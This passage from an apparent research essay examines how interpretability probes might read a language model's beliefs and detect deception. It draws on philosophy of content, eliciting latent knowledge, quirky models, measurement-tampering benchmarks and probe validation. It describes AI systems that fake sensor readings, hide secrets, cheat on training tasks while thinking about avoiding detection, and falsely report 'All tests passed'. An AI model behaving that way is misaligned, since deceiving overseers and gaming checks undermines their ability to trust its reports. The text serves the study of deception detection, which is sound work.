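Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on this. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. They conclude that the model is not sensitive to whether its words can be understood. An externalist can accept the same example and conclude instead that the two models mean different things, but neither side expects to find the meaning in the activations alone.

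A truth probe could still be useful if model outputs had no meaning. The researcher would decide what each sentence means, and the probe would predict whether it is true on that reading. But we could no longer say that the model itself represents a fact about Peano, or that it lies.

### Adding the environment or settling for narrow content

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, asks what externalism means for researchers who want to describe an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, such as what it takes to be true and what its goals are. A list of active concepts is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that aims not to kill humans. As a long-term goal, Chalmers proposes a "thought log" of these attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record that it has the goal of winning and assigns a probability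 of 0.8 to winning if it makes a certain queen move. The attitudes can be of a very general kind that even a thermostat has, so researchers can do this work without first settling whether AI systems have minds.

If externalism is right, two systems with the same activations may need different log entries. Chalmers first suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment as well as the activations. However, it may not be obvious in advance how to specify those facts, and some may be unknown. He also suggests recording only narrow content, which depends on internal states alone and so is the same for both systems. Instead of "water", the log would use a description such as "the clear liquid around here". Chalmers thinks this usually loses little explanatory power. An interpreter could also combine the two approaches, using environmental facts where they are available and descriptions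 elsewhere.

Internalists explain narrow content by the role a concept plays in reasoning, which they take to be at least part of its meaning. Both twins infer "this is drinkable" from "this is water", so they share that part. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of inferences fits too many interpretations. An electronic circuit can follow the rule for "and" whether its ones and zeros stand for true and false or for high and low voltage. Chalmers notes that theories of mental content increasingly use both a state's role and its correlations with the world, because neither seems sufficient by itself.

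Whether the description "the clear liquid around here" leaves out anything important depends on what a probe is for. It leaves out nothing a developer needs to predict what a model will write next, because identical models respond identically to the same text, whatever that liquid is.

Checking whether the model is right requires information from outside the model. "Burning hydrogen produces the clear liquid around here" is true on Earth and false on Twin Earth, as it should be, but we have to know which planet "here" is on. It is also unclear where "here" is when a model runs in one country and answers a user in another. "The liquid that people called 'water' in the training text" would be a better description, but to apply it we must still find out what those people were talking about.

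Replacing a name with a plausible description can turn a false claim into a true one. All Luke has read about Peano is the false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete. If we replace "Peano" in that claim with "the person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete", it becomes trivially true. The same problem would arise for a model that had learned about Peano only from that sentence, and its thought log would not show the error. "The person called 'Peano' in the training text" avoids the mistake, but the interpreter again has to look outside the model to find out who that is.

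More ordinary cases can arise whenever one model serves many customers. Suppose two companies give the same AI agent identical instructions, including one to wipe the server called "atlas". At the first company, atlas is a spare test machine, and at the second it holds the payroll. The activations are the same in both cases, and so is the narrow content, "the server called 'atlas' on this network". A probe on these activations can detect whether the agent plans to wipe a server, but it can't be used to warn the second company that its payroll is at risk.

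### A horse detector that fires at a cow

Externalism is the view that surroundings help determine what a state means, but it doesn't explain how. The simplest proposal is that a state means whatever it correlates with. Probing relies heavily on this idea, which philosophers have long known to have a problem.

Suppose a unit in a network responds to horses, and one night it also responds to a cow in a dark field. The network seems to have mistaken the cow for a horse, but the unit might instead mean "horse or cow at night", in which case there is no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

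Suppose a test set has 1,000 scenes, of which 400 show a horse, 50 show a cow at night and 550 show neither. The unit fires at every horse and every cow at night, and at nothing else.

| What the unit might mean | Scenes it gets right | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 95% | 0.74 bits |
| Horse or cow at night | 100% | 0.99 bits |

The second meaning fits better. A rule that picked the best-correlated meaning would always choose something like it, because we can widen the description of a state's meaning to include any case that looked like an error. No state could then be wrong, so none would count as a representation under Harding's criterion that a representation must be able to get things wrong.

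This affects how we interpret experiments on truth probes. If a model strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago, a probe may give a high truth score to the claim that he was born there. This could mean that the model represents a false claim as true, or that the direction the probe reads means "endorsed" and the reading is accurate. Lu found that directions followed endorsement more closely than correctness when the two conflicted. But we would expect the same result if the direction represented truth and the model were sometimes mistaken. Lu's result therefore doesn't settle what the direction means, although it does show what a user can infer from the score.

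A common answer is based on function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but hearts exist today because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers apply the same idea to representation. If a process selected a state because the state responded to horses, the state means "horse", and its response to a cow is an error.

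Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something (summarised in Rhee (2026), *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*). The state must carry information about the thing, and it must have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. In a neural network, this selection happens through training. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning for factual accuracy can meet the second condition, because an answer's success then depends on how the world is. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. For instance, learning to predict which moves a board game allows could lead a model to track where the pieces are.

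A unit's training history does not always determine a single meaning, though. If the training data contained no cows at night, a detector for horses and a detector for "horse or cow at night" would have done equally well. Defenders can reply that the unit survived training because it responded to horses, and that "or cow at night" adds nothing to that explanation. Another reply is to look at what the network does next. If it predicts that a torch would reveal a mane, and the torch reveals horns, the prediction was wrong whatever the training data contained.

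It may also be unclear what training selected for. Human raters reward answers they think are correct, so training would reinforce a state that tracked what raters accept as much as one that tracked truth, and more where the raters were wrong. On a functional theory, that state would be working properly when it marked a popular misconception as acceptable. Whether a truth direction means "true" or "accepted" would then depend on how developers chose and checked the training answers.

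Another difficulty is that training adjusts the whole network together. The network could recognise animals perfectly even if each unit responded to a strange mixture, such as horses, submarines and tarantula legs, as long as the other units compensated. No single unit would then have the function of detecting horses.

Finally, a state's function depends on its past. If random numbers happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model, the activations would be the same, but nothing would have selected them. A strict functional theory implies that these states mean nothing. Some philosophers think such cases refute the theory. If the theory is nevertheless correct, interpreting an activation requires knowing the model's training history, which a probe doesn't receive as input.

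### Why belief is not enough for knowledge

Reading everything a model believes would still not show what it knows, because a model can know something only if it is true. Knowing is therefore called a factive state, as are seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained. Luke can believe that Peano proved the incompleteness theorem, but he cannot know it, because Peano didn't prove it.

The model trained before Starmer's departure may have known in early July who the prime minister was. It might still have known on July 21 if he had stayed in office. Because he had left by then, it could only believe that he was prime minister. Its activations would have been the same in either case, so no probe could detect whether it knew this or only believed it.

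Knowledge also requires more than a true belief. Someone who happens to look at a stopped clock at the right moment believes the correct time but does not know it. Similarly, a model might learn a claim from invented documents, and the claim might be true by luck. This applies even to arithmetic, where truth does not depend on the outside world. Activations might show that a model recalled the product of two numbers instead of calculating it, but not whether the multiplication table it learned from was reliable.

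Many philosophers analyse knowledge as belief that meets further conditions, including truth. On that analysis, a probe might read the mental part, while the rest depends on the world. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues instead that knowing is itself a mental state, and that we cannot break it down into belief plus other conditions. If he is right, two systems that are identical inside can be in different mental states, and even a perfect internal reading would miss part of the mind.

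Williamson argues that knowledge can explain an action better than true belief can. In his example, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house despite the danger of being caught. The burglar's knowledge that there was a diamond in the house explains this better than a true belief that there was one. The true belief might have rested on a false tip that the diamond was under the bed, and then the burglar would probably have looked there, found nothing and left.

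Knowledge can help to predict an AI agent's behaviour for the same reason. Two identical agents respond in the same way to the same input. But an agent that relies on a false tip about a file's location will soon open an empty folder, while one with a correct tip will find the file. The agents then receive different inputs and may act differently. An internal reading taken at the start cannot show which agent will open the empty folder.

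Researchers often use "know" more loosely, as in the titles *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* and *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. In both studies, the labels for which statements or answers were true came from outside the activations.

### What would make an internal state a belief?

According to Williams and colleagues, a common strategy for lie detection is to find a model's "beliefs" and look for mismatches with its output. This requires a way to recognise a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards. An internal state can meet each standard to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat that state as a belief.

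| Standard | What it requires | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs | "Accepted by scientists" may fit the same labels |
| Coherence | Readings are consistent across negations, paraphrases and combinations of statements | "Believed by most Westerners" may be just as consistent |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding the state works across subjects | Properties other than truth can also appear across subjects |
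| Use | The model relies on the state as it would on a belief | It is hard to test without knowing how the model produces its output |

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model that believes it is even should not also believe it is odd.

To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein describe a prompt that asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. A researcher shifts the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the original state as a belief. Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments are a simpler test of this kind, because they measured only whether the model labelled a statement true or false. The harder cases depend on the model's aims, since true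 beliefs help a model whether its aim is to inform people or to deceive them.

The accuracy standard makes belief depend partly on the world. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, but a developer who controlled all that data could give a model beliefs that were reasonable and false. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why models succeed, although they allow that reasonableness may suit some models trained on synthetic data. Suppose two models have the same weights, but one was trained on accurate text and the other on the same text in a world where most of it is false. They are equally coherent and uniform, and they use their internal states in the same way. But under a strict accuracy standard, the second model's states are less belief-like.

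In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that these standards do not distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, or treating it as good enough to act on. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Like beliefs, acceptances guide what someone says, have to be fairly consistent and can concern any subject. To tell the two apart, we need to watch how they change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptances also vary with the practical stakes.

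To test whether the sales assistant believes the car is sound or only accepts that claim, a researcher could keep the dealer's notes about the gearbox fixed and change only how much a wrong answer would cost the buyer. If the assistant treats the car as sound when a mistake would cost little but not when it would cost a lot, it was probably accepting the claim without believing it. The researcher could then keep the cost fixed and change the notes to check that the assistant responds to evidence.

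Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish belief from acceptance, because training labels usually record only whether a statement is true. This problem comes from the labels and may not affect every probe. In the role-playing experiments, a truth probe's readings barely changed when a model spoke as Darwin, so probes can already distinguish endorsing a claim from some kinds of going along with it. Researchers could also vary the evidence and the stakes separately and record the probe's score. But they would first have to use behaviour to establish which examples are beliefs and which are acceptances, and Friedman and Duede consider designing such a dataset a research task in itself.

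Behaviour also has limits as evidence. Economists can find out what a person believes by offering bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. This was one reason Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking inside models. They also wrote that models had few ways to act and did no long-term planning. Agents now search the web, edit files and work through long tasks, so they produce far more of the behaviour that Friedman and Duede want researchers to study.

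## What can an internal reading establish when outside evidence is added?

A reading of what a model endorses becomes evidence about the world once someone has measured how often the model is right. Suppose a model endorses 500 of 1,000 statements about geography and 500 of 1,000 about tax law, and rejects the rest. Researchers check all the statements against reference works. In geography, 90% of the endorsed statements and 10% of the rejected ones are true. In tax law, the figures are 60% and 40%.

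In both subjects, a probe is right 95% of the time about whether the model endorses or rejects a statement. It marks 500 statements as endorsed in each subject. The model endorses 475 of these and rejects 25.

| Statements marked as endorsed | Number | True in geography | True in tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model really endorses them | 475 | 427.5 | 285 |
| Model really rejects them | 25 | 2.5 | 10 |
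| All | 500 | 430 (86%) | 295 (59%) |

The probe is equally good in both subjects, but its mark is much stronger evidence of truth in geography. If $q$ is the share of marked statements that the model really endorses, and $r_e$ and $r_r$ are the shares of endorsed and rejected statements that are true, then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{marked}) = q\,r_e + (1-q)\,r_r.$$

A perfect probe would raise the result only to 90% in geography and 60% in tax law. A better probe would add only one percentage point in tax law, so anyone who wants better answers there needs a better model or a law book.

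The value of $q$ also depends on how many statements the model endorses. If it endorsed only 100 of the 1,000 geography statements, the same probe would mark 95 of those and 45 of the 900 rejected ones, and only 64% of the marked statements would be true.

The formula assumes that the probe makes mistakes equally often on true and false statements. There is some reason to doubt this, because correct answers still scored a little higher on Lu's correctness directions when endorsement was the same. A researcher can avoid the assumption by directly checking a random sample of marked statements. With 100 checks, an estimate of 86% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The sample has to resemble the statements on which people will use the probe, so a figure for geography can't be applied to tax law. But there are some statements that no one can check.

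### A diamond and a deceived camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others might let a thief take it and make the camera show a diamond anyway. To predict that false picture accurately, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting the AI to report such information.

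An obvious approach is to train a second output, called a reporter, to answer questions about the diamond from the predictor's internal computation. People supply the training answers for scenes simple enough that they can be sure what happened. Two different kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly. One, a direct translator, puts what the predictor represents into words. The other, a human simulator, answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

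| What has happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief took it in full view of the camera | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief took it, and the AI made the camera show a diamond | "Gone" | "Safe" |
| A thief swapped it for a copy that also fools the AI | "Safe" | "Safe" |

The training scenes resemble those in the top two rows, where the reporters agree. If the people labelling the scenes make systematic mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it copies those mistakes.

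The last row shows why a perfect reporter inherits the model's errors. The diamond is gone, but the AI takes it to be safe, and the direct translator faithfully reports that belief. If the copy produces exactly the same sensor data as the diamond, the top and bottom rows are twin cases, and no reporter could distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to learn what the AI knows, and a solution would deal only with the third row.

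"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for training data that would favour the direct translator, a reporter that answers questions using what the vault's AI knows. For example, a person could operate the vault, stage thefts that fool other people, and supply the correct labels. But a reporter could also fit those labels by simulating a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person might think of. That reporter would fail when the AI used a trick based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants might teach people the physics, but training such assistants could take far more computation than training the vault's AI.

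The predictor may also have no variable for "diamond". It might instead represent what is at each point in space, and the reporter would need to translate that into human terms. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, so these examples show how a training method could fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the problem into mathematics. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the answerer's best guess. If $Y$ is the fact in question and $o$ is everything the AI observes, the answer $y$ is honest when

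$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every alternative } y',$$

where $P_A$ is the probability according to the AI's own picture of the world. An honest AI can be wrong, and a dishonest one can be right by accident, like the prisoner in Sartre's story. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations put it in a position to guess correctly. In the table above, the AI facing a perfect copy is not in that position.

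The main theorem concerns training by feedback on answers. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes on the training examples, but would miss subtler faults elsewhere. An AI that gives its honest judgement and one that predicts the engineer's verdict then receive the same rewards throughout training. If the training method does not favour one equally capable AI over another, it may produce the one that predicts the verdict. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and the AI can learn to predict them, every fully capable AI will predict the engineer's verdict.

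The theorem is less discouraging than the paper's title, because it shows only that honesty is not guaranteed, and it applies only to methods that choose between AIs by their behaviour alone. Real training favours some solutions over others, and researchers can choose where in a model to place a probe. Experiments are needed to find out whether either of these helps.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

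In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for instance, a model should accept 23 + 45 = 68 for Alice, but for Bob it should reject 68 and accept 78, where the first digit is one too high. The researchers fine-tuned eight models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

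They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, as with the allies in Jayabahu's game. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer. The best method closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts.

A harder test used only Alice's easiest questions for training and Bob's hardest for testing, since people can usually supply labels only for easy cases. Mallen and colleagues measured the result as

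$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{Alice}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}.$$

The two reference values here are the average scores of probes trained on Bob's own answers (0.53) and on Alice's (0.87). The best probe reached 0.79, which closes about 75% of the gap. Closing the whole gap would still have given only 0.87, because the models represented the hard questions imperfectly.

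These results are good evidence that a probe can behave more like the direct translator than a theorem about indifferent training would suggest. But it helped that the models had practised giving correct answers to Alice, so they could readily compute them. The choice of layer also mattered, since probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer at which a probe's advantage over chance is at least 95% of its maximum. Contrast-consistent search rarely followed the false output, but it was less accurate, and training it on all the questions instead of only the easy ones made it worse.

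Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that needed no examples of Bob's errors. It measured how far the activations for a new question were from those typical of Alice's easy questions, and separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. But every normal example contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names of each type and tested on names absent from the detector's training data. No detector worked for every model and task. For Mistral 7B, detection became harder or did not improve on every task except modular addition. For Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROCs outside arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

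### Fooling the sensors in a program

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the diamond story into short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a vault, and then a "robber" and a "protector" take actions. Three sensors check the vault's contents for a diamond's shine, a diamond's hardness and the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond and rewrite the sensors so that they still report one.

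The researchers used a set of simple programs on which the sensors are always right and a larger set on which they are sometimes wrong. A detector could learn from both sets but had no labels showing whether the diamond was present in the larger one. It had to separate programs that kept the diamond from those that only fooled all three sensors.

Several methods beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets, including one made up of stories about an AI that might fake its profits. None did much better than the baselines on the fourth, which was about whether computer code was correct. On the profit stories, probes trained only on trusted examples did worse than chance. A more successful method trained a probe on cases in which the sensors disagreed. When sensors disagree, something has gone wrong, even if nobody knows whether the diamond is there. Several imperfect outside measurements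 can therefore partly make up for a missing label.

### Reporters that use words

Researchers later replaced the probe's single score with text. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two earlier methods, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, that train a separate decoder to interpret activations. It instead trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model has represented.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain activations in ordinary language. AI agents that used these explanations did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the explanations suggested that it was thinking about how to avoid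 detection. In another case, the explanations helped researchers find the training data that made an early Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages. The finding in the second case is easier to trust because researchers can inspect the training data themselves.

The explanations can also contain false claims, as *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out. Fluent text can come from something other than the activations it is supposed to describe. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks used to evaluate such methods, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the describing model could infer from the original input.

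Text-only methods sometimes reveal a model's secret better than methods that read its internals. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, gave advice suited to a woman but said it had no information about the user's gender. Methods that read activations were consistently useful in helping another model guess the secret, but text-only methods helped more, particularly writing the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting it continue.

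In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) changed the training feedback instead of reading activations. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for agreeing with users' sums even when the sums were wrong, but each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In testing, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a description the model had never seen. The rate of wrongful agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs did not produce this improvement. A model may still learn to predict its evaluator under this method, but the prompt can describe a better evaluator for it to predict. The experiment used one-digit sums, so it doesn't show whether a model can predict an ideal evaluator of questions that people can't answer.

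### One check among several

The optimistic case for reading internals is that a capable deceptive AI could say whatever its developers want to hear, but faking the computation that produces its words would probably be much harder. The quirky models and Anthropic's audits give this some support, since internal readings contained information that the models' answers concealed.

Neel Nanda, who wrote *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* with Smith and Chughtai, once thought interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but argued against that view in 2025. Current tools miss some of what a model represents, and researchers have no independent record of a model's thoughts to test them against. Finding a sign of deception can be good evidence of deception, but failing to find one is weak evidence of its absence. A model might also learn to compute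 in ways the tools cannot read. Behavioural methods have serious problems too, so Nanda recommends combining imperfect checks, but doubts that any combination will be highly reliable for an AI far more capable than people. Nanda is less sure how much large numbers of AI researchers might improve the tools.

How much a probe adds to other checks depends on whether it misses the same cases they do. Suppose an AI takes 1,000 harmful actions. A monitor that reads its written reasoning misses 100 of them, and a probe misses 200. If the failures are independent, both miss only 20. If the probe misses all 100 of the actions that the monitor misses, it adds nothing. Mallen and colleagues similarly argue that an ELK method can be useful without being more accurate than other sources if its errors are different. Ashuach and colleagues found that most of the information probes use to predict errors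 is also available from the question, so a developer would need to measure whether a probe's failures are independent. Because probes take little compute, a developer can run one on every conversation and send suspicious cases to a slower check.

### How to validate a reading

Suppose a company wants a probe to catch a coding agent that falsely reports "All tests passed". The company first has to decide what the probe should detect. Whether the report is false depends on what happened when the tests ran, which the agent may not know. The company can instead look in the activations for whether the agent represents its report as false. Smith and colleagues' objections about intention apply less to this property, because the company can check whether the agent received a failure message before it wrote the report.

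Next, the company lists everything that coincides with the property in the training examples. If the researchers instructed the agent to lie, every false report follows such an instruction. Every false report may also follow a failure message, and the honest reports may all come from easier projects. The names "Alice" and "Bob" were a coincidence of this kind. Less obviously, what a model knows can coincide with what it says. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) separated the two for mathematics problems. It trained one probe on whether the model knew that a problem was solvable and another on whether the model said it was, and found different directions.

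The company then tests the probe on cases where the coincidences break down.

| Test case | Correct reading | What a wrong reading would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees a failure and reports it | Low | The probe detects failure messages |
| The agent is told to lie but reports a real pass honestly | Low | The probe detects the instruction |
| The agent sees a failure and reports a pass, with no instruction to lie | High | The probe needs the instruction to work |
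| A broken test program shows a pass, and the agent reports it | Low | The probe detects something other than the agent's own view |

As with conflict cases, the company should report the scores for each row separately. It should also give the same text to a second model or a text-only classifier, to check whether the probe detects anything private to the agent. If the probe fails on a row, mixed training may repair it, but the company then needs to test the repaired probe on new kinds of cases that were absent from its training.

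In the bottom row, the probe gives the right reading and the report is still false. Only an outside check can catch this, such as rerunning the tests on another machine. Suppose the probe flags 300 of 10,000 reports, and reruns show that 90 of the 300 are false. The company also reruns 500 of the 9,700 unflagged reports, chosen at random, and finds that 5 are false. That suggests about 97 of the unflagged reports are false, so the probe caught roughly half of all the false reports. The company can check the logs of the 5 it missed to see whether the agent knew about the failure. The probe needs work if the agent knew, and otherwise the test program does. The reruns also supply labelled errors, and Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can be impossible to build without them.

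These figures hold only for the version of the agent the company tested. A developer could also make the probe useless by training on its score. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking readings would encourage it to satisfy whatever reads its internal states. The company can guard against both problems by repeating the random reruns after each update and keeping the probe's score out of training.
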